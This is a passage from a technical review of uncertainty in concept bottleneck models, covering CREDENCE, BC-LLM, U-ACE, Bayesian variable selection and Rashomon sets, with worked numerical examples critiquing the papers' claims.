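(η′_S − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S) ≤ χ²

The limit χ² is the 99th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per corrected concept. For one concept, the limit is 6.63, so the logit moves by √6.63 ≈ 2.58 standard deviations.

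Suppose the mean logits of "yellow primary color" and "yellow crown" are −1 and −0.5, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. Correcting the color concept to "present" raises its logit to 1.58. The crown's mean logit then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06 to 1.56, so its probability at the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.83. The variance of the crown's logit falls from 1 to 0.36.

The 99% level controls how far a correction can move the logits. It isn't a coverage rate, because a logit has no recorded true value that the region could contain.

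The concept probabilities can be checked against labels, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues did so. Their expected calibration errors were lower than those of a CBM that passes yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor:

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Joint distribution per input |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Birds | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | 4.9% | 2.2% |

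A slower model that predicts concepts one after another did better on the synthetic data, at 13.5%. The bird figures measure calibration against the species-wide labels. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, produced the labels for CIFAR-10, so the probabilities are calibrated to CLIP's labels and not necessarily to what the photographs show.

Joint modeling made corrections more effective. Concept accuracy rose much faster with each correction than in the ordinary CBM, and species accuracy also improved, especially after the first few corrections. The confidence-region rule may explain only part of this improvement. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared several rules and found that a simpler rule called "Hard" usually gave the best or nearly the best label accuracy, while the confidence region was often better for concept accuracy.

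### Separate scores for ambiguity and ignorance

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, by Tanmoy Mukherjee and colleagues, introduces CREDENCE, a text model that uses different parts of one network to estimate uncertainty caused by limited training data and uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the text. For the restaurant review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose," a 60% probability that the service was good could mean that the model has rarely encountered "I suppose" or that the reviewer was ambivalent.

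A frozen language model first turns the review into a list of numbers. Five small concept heads then each predict a probability for every concept. The heads differ in their number of trainable parameters, their dropout rates and how they summarize the text. From their outputs, CREDENCE computes:

- **the epistemic score:** the variance of the five probabilities;
- **the credal interval:** the range from the lowest of the five to the highest;
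- **the label:** the output of a linear classifier applied to the average probabilities.

Mukherjee and colleagues get the aleatoric score from a separate head, which they train on the annotators' labels to predict whether a concept is ambiguous in the text.

The credal intervals also give a range for the score of each label. To find the lowest score, the model uses the bottom of the interval for concepts with positive weights and the top for concepts with negative weights. The highest score uses the opposite ends. With weights of 2 and −1, intervals of [0.6, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.5], and no constant term:

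lowest score = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

highest score = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.5

If there are only two labels, a sigmoid turns this into a probability between 0.67 and 0.82.

These bounds are exact if each concept can take any value in its interval independently of the other, but the heads' predictions for the two concepts may vary together. Suppose one head predicts 0.6 for the first concept and 0.1 for the second, another predicts 0.8 and 0.5, and the rest fall on the line between them. Every head then gives a score of 1.1, although the stated range is 0.7 to 1.5. The calculation also holds the weights 2 and −1 fixed, so the range doesn't include uncertainty about them.

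#### What the ambiguity score measures

Mukherjee and colleagues' main test uses CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. They report a rank correlation of 0.785 between the aleatoric score and annotator disagreement, compared with 0.356 for the best baseline, an ensemble of five CBMs. However, the baselines did not train on any disagreement labels. The paper's own ablations show how much this matters:

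| Model | Trained on annotators' ambiguity labels | Correlation with "disagreement" | Correlation with label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five CBMs | No | 0.356 | 0.189 |
| CREDENCE without the aleatoric head | No | 0.356 | 0.285 |
| CREDENCE, aleatoric head trained on the size of concept errors | No | 0.523 | 0.279 |
| CREDENCE | Yes | 0.785 | 0.287 |

Without the extra labels or the head that uses them, CREDENCE does no better than the ensemble. Some of the gain comes from an error-based training signal and the rest from the labels. A fair comparison would give an ordinary CBM the same head, trained on the same labels. The result still supports Mukherjee and colleagues' narrower point that disagreement between models is a poor substitute for labels from people.

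The test also counts the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown" as disagreement, even when the annotators agree. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) defines this label to mean that the text does not express the concept. Its example is a review that praises the lobster and the decor, criticizes the waiter and doesn't mention noise. If all five annotators mark noise as "unknown", they agree completely, but the test counts this as 100% disagreement.

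Abraham and colleagues found that at least three of the five annotators chose the same label for 98.6% of the aspects in this dataset. They put every review without such a majority, along with all its edited versions, in the training set, so the test set contains none of the most disputed cases.

CREDENCE's results fit the view that the score mostly detects missing information. The correlation is highest for noise, the aspect that reviews most often leave out. Reviews with high scores average 4.2 words, against 12.1 for the others, and include "Disappointing." and "Been there many times." The correlation is much lower on two datasets about more subjective judgments (0.445 for hate speech and 0.198 for emotions). But training the head on the entropy of the votes, which does measure disagreement, still gave a correlation of 0.756 on CEBaB, so split votes and unmentioned aspects may often occur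 in the same reviews.

Detecting missing information is useful because no amount of training data would reveal a noise level that a text doesn't mention or a bird's wing that is hidden. But a score that does this well may still fail to flag a visible wing whose markings two birders would describe differently.

#### What the five heads measure

The epistemic score's correlation of 0.287 with errors is modest. At CREDENCE's accuracy of 71.6%, this correlation means that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about 68% of the time. The ensemble's correlation corresponds to about 62%, and chance would give 50%. CREDENCE is also faster than the ensemble, taking 1.4 times as long as a single CBM to make a prediction, while the ensemble takes five times as long.

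This test looks at errors in the overall label and averages the score over all the concepts, so it can't show whether disagreement about "good service" identifies mistakes about service. It also doesn't show that the score is epistemic. An epistemic score would fall as the training data grow, and Mukherjee and colleagues could test this by training the heads on 10%, 50% and 100% of the reviews.

The width of the credal interval depends heavily on how the researchers set up the heads. On the same data, the average width was 0.023 with five identically configured heads and 0.112 with CREDENCE's varied heads. The width also grows with the number of heads, from 0.078 with three to 0.195 with twenty, because adding a head can widen the range between the minimum and maximum but never narrow it. The paper reports a width of 0.034 for a single head, but under its definition that width must be zero,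 because the minimum and maximum of one number are the same.

Mukherjee and colleagues call the bounds conservative, but nothing establishes how often they contain the right probability. A rate can be calculated only for how often the range of several heads' estimates would contain another head's estimate, and only if the heads were interchangeable. With five heads, a sixth head's estimate would fall within their range unless it were the lowest or highest of the six, so the chance is 4/6, or 67%. With twenty heads, the chance for a twenty-first is 19/21, or 90%. Even this calculation doesn't strictly apply to CREDENCE, because its heads have different designs and so aren't interchangeable.

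More importantly, the five heads can all be wrong in the same way, because they use the same frozen representation and are trained on the same labels. If they predict between 0.90 and 0.95 for a type of review in which the service is good only 70% of the time, the interval is narrow but excludes the true rate. A guaranteed coverage rate requires a further step with held-out data, such as conformal prediction.

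### Choosing which concept to correct

People who can check only a few concepts could use uncertainty to decide which to check first. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing ProbCBM's concept predictions with the correct labels, one at a time for each of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing color and beak shape. Species accuracy rose faster when they corrected the most uncertain groups first than when they used a random order, and it reached 100% once they had corrected every group.

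The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because every bird of a species has the same labels, so a complete set of correct labels practically identifies the species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that their linear label predictors were at least 98.2% accurate when given the true concept labels.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for correcting the most uncertain concept first. It assumes that the label predictor is linear, that all concepts have weights of about the same size, and that a concept's expected error is proportional to its entropy. If the probabilities are calibrated, the last assumption is roughly right: replacing a probability p with the true value of 0 or 1 changes it by 2p(1 − p) on average. But the weights can differ greatly. Suppose "red crown" has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 4, while "yellow belly" has a probability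 of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5:

| Concept | Expected change in the concept | Expected change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Yellow belly | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The belly is more uncertain, but checking the crown is likely to matter more. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* ranks concepts by how much correcting them would improve the prediction. Its formula uses the true concept values, so the ranking can explain a mistake afterward, but a birder can't use it to choose which concept to check.

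Ordering concept corrections well may not require a separate variance for each concept. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) trained ordinary CBMs with a different loss and ordered the corrections by concept probabilities alone. On bird images, these models gained more from corrections than ProbCBM did with its variances, although the new loss may also have improved the predictions.

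CREDENCE has two scores for choosing which concepts to correct, one aleatoric and one epistemic. On CEBaB, correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for those with the highest epistemic scores. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that annotators disagree most about the concepts that matter most for the label, and recommend correcting those first.

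The evidence for this explanation is weak. SST-2 has no labels for annotator disagreement, yet it had the largest gain. The paper describes correcting the top five concepts, but CEBaB has only four, and correcting all four would produce the same gain in any order. The paper also lists random selection as a third strategy but doesn't report its results, so it isn't clear whether the epistemic order is better than a random one.

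The recommendation also conflicts with how accurate the model already is. Splitting the CEBaB reviews at the median of each score gives these accuracies:

| | Low aleatoric score | High aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic score | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic score | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Mukherjee and colleagues would send the group with 85.7% accuracy to human checkers, because people may reasonably disagree about those reviews. But if the high score means that a review doesn't mention the service, a checker won't find the answer in the text either.

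A model can also use concept uncertainty without human help. *ReCBM* (2026) has a module that refines concept predictions using the relationships between them and the uncertainty assigned to each. In one experiment, the researchers made some confident predictions wrong and some uncertain ones right. They then corrected only the uncertainty, marking wrong predictions as fully uncertain and right ones as fully certain. Concept and label accuracy both improved as they corrected the uncertainty of more predictions. This shows that accurate uncertainty would help the module, but the researchers had to know which predictions were wrong to supply it.

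### When people are uncertain too

Most of these correction experiments treat the dataset's labels as answers from a person who is always certain and right. A person looking at the photograph may be unsure or wrong, especially if a branch hides the wing. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people can express doubt.

The original bird annotators could mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but a concept model needs a probability. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice sometimes greatly affected how much the corrections helped. It's also unclear which alternatives the annotator had in mind. Someone who marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but rule out rounded. Spreading the remaining probability over all the other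 beak shapes made the corrections substantially less effective.

To get more precise answers, the researchers recruited 89 people to label two bird photographs each. For each of 28 groups of concepts, participants selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 such judgments. The models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs.

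Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though partly because they correctly gave many rare colors a probability of zero. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely concepts and too high for likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suggest that participants saved effort by selecting only a few options and rounding high probabilities up to 100.

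Part of the measured error may come from the reference answers, which were averages over all birds of the same species. The researchers acknowledge that these averages are not definitive. A participant who gives a hidden wing a 50% chance of being striped will look underconfident if the species always has striped wings, even though the answer is reasonable for the photograph.

The same answer can harm a prediction. In the standard procedure, a person's probability replaces the model's. If the model assigns "striped wing" a probability of 0.95 because it recognized the bird's head, a birder who is unsure and answers 0.5 will lower the score of the correct species. Collins and colleagues found that uncertain answers made some correct predictions incorrect and corrected some that were wrong.

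Training on uncertain labels made the models better at using such answers, as long as the labels weren't too uncertain, but it didn't fully solve the problem on CUB-S. Some concept labels now come from language models instead of people, and *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the uncertainty of those labels and uses it in training. Collins and colleagues propose models that learn when to rely on a person's correction. They also suggest considering what the person is likely to know when choosing questions, since the concepts hardest for the model may be just as hard for a birder.

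## Uncertainty about which concepts a prediction depends on

People can agree that a bird's wing is striped and still not know whether the stripes belong in the explanation of its species. In an ordinary CBM, the developers choose the list of concepts before training, and the explanation does not show whether another list would have produced different reasons.

Accuracy isn't enough to determine which concept list is right, because models can be similarly accurate while using different concepts in their explanations. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares general-purpose concept lists with lists that a language model generated for the task. Across four image networks, models using the general lists were only 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate, although the paper describes the generated lists as full of spurious correlations.

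### Bayesian variable selection

Bayesian variable selection gives a probability to every set of variables that a model might use. Applied to concepts, it follows Bayes' rule:

p(c | X, y) ∝ p(y | c, X) × p(c)

Here c is a set of concepts, X the inputs and y their labels. The prior p(c) is the set's probability before anyone looks at the data. The term p(y | c, X) is the probability that a model with these concepts assigns to the observed labels, averaged over all the weights the concepts could have. This averaging penalizes useless concepts, because most non-zero weights on them make the fit worse.

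Suppose this leaves three possible sets for the woodpecker: crown and wing with a probability of 0.6, crown and belly with 0.3, and wing alone with 0.1. The posterior inclusion probability of a concept is the total probability of the sets that contain it, so it is 0.9 for the crown, 0.7 for the wing and 0.3 for the belly. The 0.7 is the probability that wing stripes belong in the model, not the probability that a particular bird's wing is striped.

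Listing every set becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Fifteen concepts can form 32,768 sets, and the 112 bird concepts can form more than 10³³. Software therefore usually samples sets instead. It starts with one set, repeatedly proposes a change, and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new set is compared with the old one. The share of visited sets that contain a concept estimates its inclusion probability.

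### One step of BC-LLM

This procedure still needs a fixed list of candidate concepts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which replaces that list with a large language model (LLM) that proposes new concepts during the search.

One of their applications concerns a hospital that already predicted the readmission of heart-failure patients from laboratory values and other tabular data. BC-LLM added four concepts from the patients' clinical notes, using 1,000 patients for training. Suppose the current four are reduced ejection fraction, uncontrolled diabetes, a history of drug use and a complex medical history. One step then works as follows:

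1. The program drops one concept, say "complex medical history", and selects a random half of the patients.
2. The LLM has already summarized each note in short keyphrases. Using the selected half, the program fits a regression that predicts readmission from the three remaining concepts and the keyphrases, and it lists the most predictive keyphrases.
3. From this list, the LLM proposes about ten replacement concepts and gives each a probability. If the list includes "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4.
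4. The LLM answers each proposed question for every patient, usually with 1 or 0, but with a probability if the note is unclear.
5. The program uses the other half of the patients to decide whether to adopt a replacement or restore the old concept.

In the simplest version, with one candidate, the last step depends on the partial Bayes factor:

B = p(y_other | y_selected, new set, X) / p(y_other | y_selected, old set, X)

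Both are probabilities of the outcomes of the 500 patients in the other half, given what the selected half shows about the weights. If B is 1 or more, the program accepts the new concept. If B is 0.2, it accepts the concept with 20% probability. The program sometimes accepts a worse set because it aims to visit each set in proportion to its probability, rather than to find only the best one. With ten candidates, the program first picks one at random, favoring those that fit well and that the LLM gave a high probability, and then applies a similar test.

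Splitting the data is a compromise between giving the LLM none of it and giving it all of it. Without any data, the LLM would propose many irrelevant concepts. If the LLM used all the data and the program treated its proposals as draws from the posterior, the acceptance probability would always be 1, so the program would never reject a bad proposal.

The program repeats the step for each of the four concepts in turn and cycles through all four several times. It then averages the predictions of the resulting concept sets.

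### Convergence and calibration

Feng and colleagues prove that BC-LLM finds the right concepts if it has enough data, even if the LLM starts with poor beliefs about which concepts matter. They score a set by the best average log-likelihood that its concepts can achieve with any weights θ:

L(c) = max over θ of E[ log p(Y | X, θ, c) ]

As the number of observations grows, the sampler's long-run distribution gives a probability approaching 1 to the set with the highest L. The theorem has ten assumptions, some of them technical, such as independent observations and a Gaussian prior on the weights. These matter most for interpreting the result:

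- One set is the best, apart from the order of its concepts, and it beats every other set by at least a fixed margin Δ.
- Whatever other concepts are in the set, some missing concept from the best set is the best one to add, and the LLM proposes it with at least a fixed probability η.
- The number of concepts that the LLM could propose is finite and grows more slowly than exponentially with the data.
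- No set contains concepts that almost duplicate one another.

The amount of data needed depends on the margin between the best set and the runner-up. If the best set has an advantage of 0.01 per patient on the log scale, its advantage across 500 held-out patients totals 5, and the program would accept a switch to the runner-up about 0.7% of the time. With an advantage of 0.001 per patient, it would accept the switch about 61% of the time.

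The convergence theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't imply that the inclusion probabilities from 1,000 patients are calibrated. If they were, about 76% of the concepts with a probability of 0.76 would belong in the best set. Feng and colleagues also show that the exact posterior is a stationary distribution of the sampler if the LLM's proposals agree perfectly with Bayes' rule, but they acknowledge that LLMs satisfy this condition only approximately. Even exact posterior probabilities are calibrated only if the prior and the model are right.

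A method that eventually converges can still be badly overconfident before it does. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) gives the example of a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 42% of the time or 60% of the time. With enough tosses, the posterior converges on the 42% hypothesis, which is closer to the truth. But after 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets.

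BC-LLM's probabilities also have sampling error, because each run kept only about 20 concept sets. The probabilities that Feng and colleagues report for readmission all fit counts out of 17. For example, "history of drug use" has 0.76, or 13 of 17, and "substance dependence" has 0.06, or 1 of 17. If the 17 sets were independent, the standard error of the 0.76 would be about 0.10, and a concept with a true probability of 5% would have a 42% chance of never appearing. The real error is probably larger, since consecutive sets differ in at most one concept. Feng and colleagues recommend around ten passes through the concepts for measuring uncertainty, but their experiments used five.

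### Tests of BC-LLM

For the bird photographs, Feng and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 37 bird families and didn't tell the LLM that the labels were species. They also tested each model on a species that was not in its training data. A good model should give uncertain, high-entropy predictions for these birds. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

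| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Entropy on the unfamiliar species |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 0.428 | 0.865 |
| CBM with concepts from a single LLM proposal | 64.0% | 0.452 | 0.663 |
| CBM that adds LLM concepts to fix its errors | 53.8% | 0.577 | 0.842 |
| CBM with human concepts and labels | 65.8% | 0.499 | 0.758 |
| Standard image network | 66.4% | 0.457 | 0.914 |

BC-LLM did best on accuracy and Brier score, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the results. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 61.4% to 74.7%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and it evaluates the predicted species, not the concepts. The high entropy on unfamiliar birds may come from averaging several models, which raises entropy whenever they disagree. An average of several ordinary CBMs would have been a useful comparison.

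To test whether BC-LLM recovers the right concepts, Feng and colleagues needed data for which those concepts were known. They took real clinical notes and simulated an outcome from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM recovered these concepts better than the other methods. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcome as well as a CBM that was given the five true concepts.

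The test counted a concept as correct if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 with those of a true concept, so "history of smoking" could count as "smoking in the present or the past". It measured how many concepts were right, but not whether concepts with a probability of 0.8 were right 80% of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover the simulation, because BC-LLM had to choose six concepts when only five mattered. Any set with the five true concepts and a sixth would be equally good in the limit.

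In predicting readmission, BC-LLM reached an AUC of 0.64, meaning that in 64% of pairs of one readmitted patient and one who was not, it gave the readmitted patient the higher risk. The hospital's original model reached 0.60, which is within BC-LLM's 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and the other methods' concepts averaged 2.1 or less.

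### When several concepts carry the same information

The share for "substance dependence" in the readmission model may be low because "history of drug use" had already taken its place, not because dependence is irrelevant. If no set contained both concepts, 14 of the 17 sets (82%) contained one of them.

Feng and colleagues give smoking status, having quit smoking and substance use as examples of closely related concepts. Suppose a posterior for readmission looks like this, with invented numbers:

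| Concepts in the set | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Frequent admissions, smoking status | 0.36 |
| Frequent admissions, having quit smoking | 0.30 |
| Frequent admissions, substance use | 0.24 |
| Frequent admissions, diabetes | 0.10 |

A method that reports only the most probable set would list frequent admissions and smoking status, without showing that this set has a probability of only 36%. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) formulates training a CBM as a search for a single most probable answer of this kind.

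Inclusion probabilities show more of the uncertainty, but they can hide the importance of a group of related concepts. Here they are 1.00 for frequent admissions, 0.36 for smoking status, 0.30 for having quit, 0.24 for substance use and 0.10 for diabetes. The median probability model, a popular rule, keeps every variable with a probability of at least 0.5. It would keep only frequent admissions, despite a 90% probability that one of the three related concepts (smoking status, having quit and substance use) belongs in the model.

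*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a linear regression with several identical copies of one variable. Under the paper's main prior, the best model for prediction includes the variable if the probability that at least one copy belongs in the model is above 0.5. The separate inclusion probabilities don't determine that probability. In the smoking example it is 90%, but it would be 66% if the three concepts entered the model independently with the same inclusion probabilities.

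Reporting a group of concepts avoids this problem. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) defines a credible set as a group of variables that has at least a stated probability of containing at least one with a real effect. Smoking status, having quit and substance use form a 90% credible set. The explanation would then be that readmission depends on frequent admissions and probably on at least one of these three concepts, but the data don't determine which.

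More data may not reduce the group to one concept. Wang and colleagues point out that if two variables are identical, each keeps an inclusion probability of about 0.5 however large the dataset is. Strong correlation also increases the amount of data needed to identify the true model. *Variations of Power-Expected-Posterior Priors in Normal Regression Models* (2016) simulated variables with correlations of 0.9. Most datasets with 500 observations did not strongly support the true model, and with 1,000 observations its average probability was only somewhat above 0.5.

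The weights are harder to interpret too. *Coverage of Credible Sets for Regression under Variable Selection* (Pal and Ghosal, 2024) proves that a modified interval for a variable's coefficient has exactly the stated coverage in the limit if the variable is uncorrelated with the others. Concepts about smoking would not meet this condition.

Grouping variables can also make a complicated posterior readable. *Expressing and visualizing model uncertainty in Bayesian variable selection* (Griffin, 2024) uses a simulation with 15 variables, eight of which have real effects. The most probable model has a probability of only 8.5%, and just two of its seven variables have real effects. It takes 15 models to reach a total probability of 50%. Griffin summarizes them by dividing the variables into blocks. In this summary, a model contains either 1 or 2, either 3 or 4, either 5 or 6, both 9 and 10 but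 neither 7 nor 8, and one of three combinations of the remaining variables.

The first three statements are true. However, variables 7 and 8 had real effects in the simulation, and 9 and 10 did not. This error is unsurprising at a 50% level, but it shows that a clear summary can still exclude variables that have real effects.

The number of ways to phrase a concept can also affect its probability. If each phrasing has an independent 50% prior chance of inclusion, the chance that at least one appears is 50% for a concept with one phrasing and 94% for a concept with four. Barbieri and colleagues recommend priors that handle redundant variables better. BC-LLM's prior comes from the LLM's suggestions, so it may favor topics that the LLM can phrase in many ways.

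### U-ACE and the choice of probe dataset

A related problem arises when researchers use concepts to explain an existing network that has no concept layer. They need a list of concepts and a probe dataset, a set of examples used to measure how the network's outputs vary with the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different probe datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. It also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, and that people could make practical use of at most 32 concepts.

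Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, developed U-ACE to make such explanations less sensitive to these choices. It uses CLIP to score how well each image matches the text of each concept. For concept k and image x, it then calculates:

- **activation:** mₖ(x) = cos(θₖ) cos(αₖ)
- **error:** sₖ(x) = sin(θₖ) sin(αₖ)

The angle θₖ between CLIP's representations of the image and the concept's text is small when the two match well. The angle αₖ measures how poorly the network's last layer can reproduce CLIP's scores for the concept across the probe dataset. The formulas come from expanding cos(θₖ ± αₖ), the range in which the true activation should lie.

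Suppose θ is 60° for two concepts, and the network represents the first well (α = 20°) and the second poorly (α = 80°). The first concept's activation is then 0.47 with an error of 0.30, and the second's is 0.09 with an error of 0.85.

U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the network's score for a label from the activations. Its prior for the weights is

w ~ N(0, λS), where S is diagonal with entries 1/εₖ²

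Here εₖ is the average error of concept k, and λ sets the overall scale. A large error gives a narrow prior around zero, so a noisy concept needs strong evidence to receive a large weight. With the errors above, the standard deviation of the prior is 2.9 times as large for the first concept as for the second. Combining the prior with the data gives a Gaussian posterior:

Σ⁻¹ = βCCᵀ + λ⁻¹S⁻¹ and μ = βΣCY

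C contains the activations, Y contains the network's scores, and β is the inverse of the noise variance. The posterior has mean μ and covariance Σ. In comparisons with other methods, U-ACE ranks each concept by its mean weight divided by the weight's standard deviation.

#### Adding irrelevant concepts

Piratla and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear fit becomes less likely to rank the only relevant concept first as irrelevant ones are added to the list. In their simplified setting, the relevant concept has an importance of 1, and each irrelevant one has a random importance centered on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a single irrelevant concept has a 97.7% chance of staying below 1. The chance that all of them stay below 1 is 79% if there are ten and 32% if there are 50.

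In the same setting, U-ACE assigns 1 to the relevant concept and 0 to the others. But the comparison is uneven, because the ordinary fit uses one noisy version of each concept while the formula for U-ACE uses the true average. With those averages, the formula would give the same values even without a penalty on noisy concepts.

Experiments provide better evidence for the prior. When Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 animal names to a list of concepts about cars and planes, U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts highly, while two ordinary linear methods, O-CBM and Y-CBM, got worse. They also used 730 concepts and two probe datasets, ADE20K and PASCAL, to explain a network that classifies scenes. For reference, they fitted a linear model to human concept labels. The table shows average differences in normalized concept ranks, so lower is better in the first two rows. TCAV is an older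 method that uses examples with concept labels.

| | TCAV | O-CBM | Y-CBM | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference, ADE20K | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Distance from the reference, PASCAL | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Change between the two datasets | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

With a standard prior, the distances were 0.39 and 0.40, so the uncertainty-aware prior matters. However, a different penalty for O-CBM reduced its distances to 0.12 and 0.11, almost as low as U-ACE's, although its explanations then changed more between datasets (0.46). The reference explanation itself changed by 0.41, so U-ACE's greater stability doesn't necessarily mean it is more accurate.

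U-ACE can also help find errors in a network's reasoning. Piratla and colleagues selected 40 ImageNet classes with known misleading associations, such as doors in pictures of doormats. U-ACE ranked a known association in the top 50 of 2,020 possible concepts for 36 of the classes, compared with 31 for O-CBM and 29 for Y-CBM.

The results on birds were much weaker. U-ACE's top ten concepts included an average of 1.34 of the ten most important concepts in the reference explanation. Choosing ten of the 112 concepts at random would give about 0.9.

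To check the uncertainty estimates directly, Piratla and colleagues compared the average errors εₖ with how often a linear classifier on the network's last layer misidentified each concept. The cosine similarity was 0.36, better than the −0.13 for repeated random estimation but far from 1. They acknowledge that U-ACE doesn't account for concepts that CLIP represents poorly.

The ranking has the same weakness as inclusion probabilities when concepts overlap. Suppose two concepts have identical activations, their weights have standard normal priors, and the data show that the weights sum to 2. Each weight then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so each concept scores 1.4. A separate concept with a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 3 and ranks above both, although their combined effect is larger and practically certain. The covariance matrix Σ contains the information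 needed to recognize the pair, but the ranking doesn't use that information.

### When the right concept is not available

BC-LLM can use data to correct a poor prior, but it can only choose among concepts the LLM proposes. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes a wrong model as more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence decreases as the sample grows. If readmission depends on skipped medication and no proposed concept captures this, data from more patients will lead BC-LLM to the best substitute, with no warning that it is one.

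The choice of substitute can be arbitrary and still look certain. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the coin is fair and the two hypotheses, 40% and 60% heads, are equally wrong. With 1,000 tosses, one hypothesis has a probability above 99% in 73% of datasets. With 10,000 tosses, this happens in 91%. If "lives alone" and "misses appointments" were equally good substitutes for skipped medication but applied to different patients, two hospitals could by chance become almost certain of different explanations.

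Concepts that have the same answers for every patient don't cause this problem, because their probabilities stay evenly split. But the answers for smoking status and having quit differ for current smokers, so a large dataset could shift the probabilities from an even split to near certainty about one concept, even if neither is the real reason.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents this overconfidence in cases from macroeconomics and neuroscience where almost all the probability went to one model, although other measures showed little difference in fit. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier proof that, with infinitely many candidate classifiers, the posterior can keep favoring bad ones no matter how much data is collected. BC-LLM's theorem excludes such cases by limiting the number of possible concepts.

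BC-LLM always selects a fixed number of concepts, so the inclusion probabilities add up to that number even if none of the concepts is right. U-ACE can instead give every concept a score near zero. Piratla and colleagues tested this with a network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones, using only unhelpful concepts such as "red or blue". Y-CBM gave these concepts scores as extreme as −75.4, while U-ACE's scores were between 0 and 0.1.

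A low score from U-ACE can also mean that the probe dataset lacks the concept. When Piratla and colleagues removed red images from the probe dataset, most other methods wrongly rated red as less important than green. U-ACE reported a large uncertainty for red, and the difference between the two colors was not statistically significant. The score is the mean divided by the standard deviation, so it is low whether red is irrelevant or missing from the dataset. A user would need to see the two numbers separately to tell which.

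## Equally accurate interpretable models that give different reasons

BC-LLM gives each set of concepts a probability, which can be badly wrong if none of the sets is right. Another approach does without probabilities. It collects the models that perform almost as well as the best one and examines how much their reasons differ. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define this collection, the Rashomon set, as

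R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

Here F is a class of models, such as all linear models, and L(f, Z) is the loss of model f on a random case Z. A model counts as good if its expected loss exceeds that of the reference model f_ref by no more than the tolerance ε. In practice, researchers estimate the expected losses from a dataset.

Fisher and colleagues then measure how much a single model relies on a variable:

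MR(f) = (expected loss of f with the variable scrambled) / (expected loss of f)

Scrambling replaces the variable's value in each case with the value from another case chosen at random. If a classifier mislabels 5% of birds, and 20% with the crown colors scrambled, its reliance on the crown is 4, the ratio of the two error rates. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the error rate.

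Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in the Rashomon set. A range of 1 to 4 for the crown means that at least one good model doesn't rely on it, while a range of 2.5 to 4 means that every good model does. The range depends only on the class of models, the data and the tolerance, not on the training algorithm.

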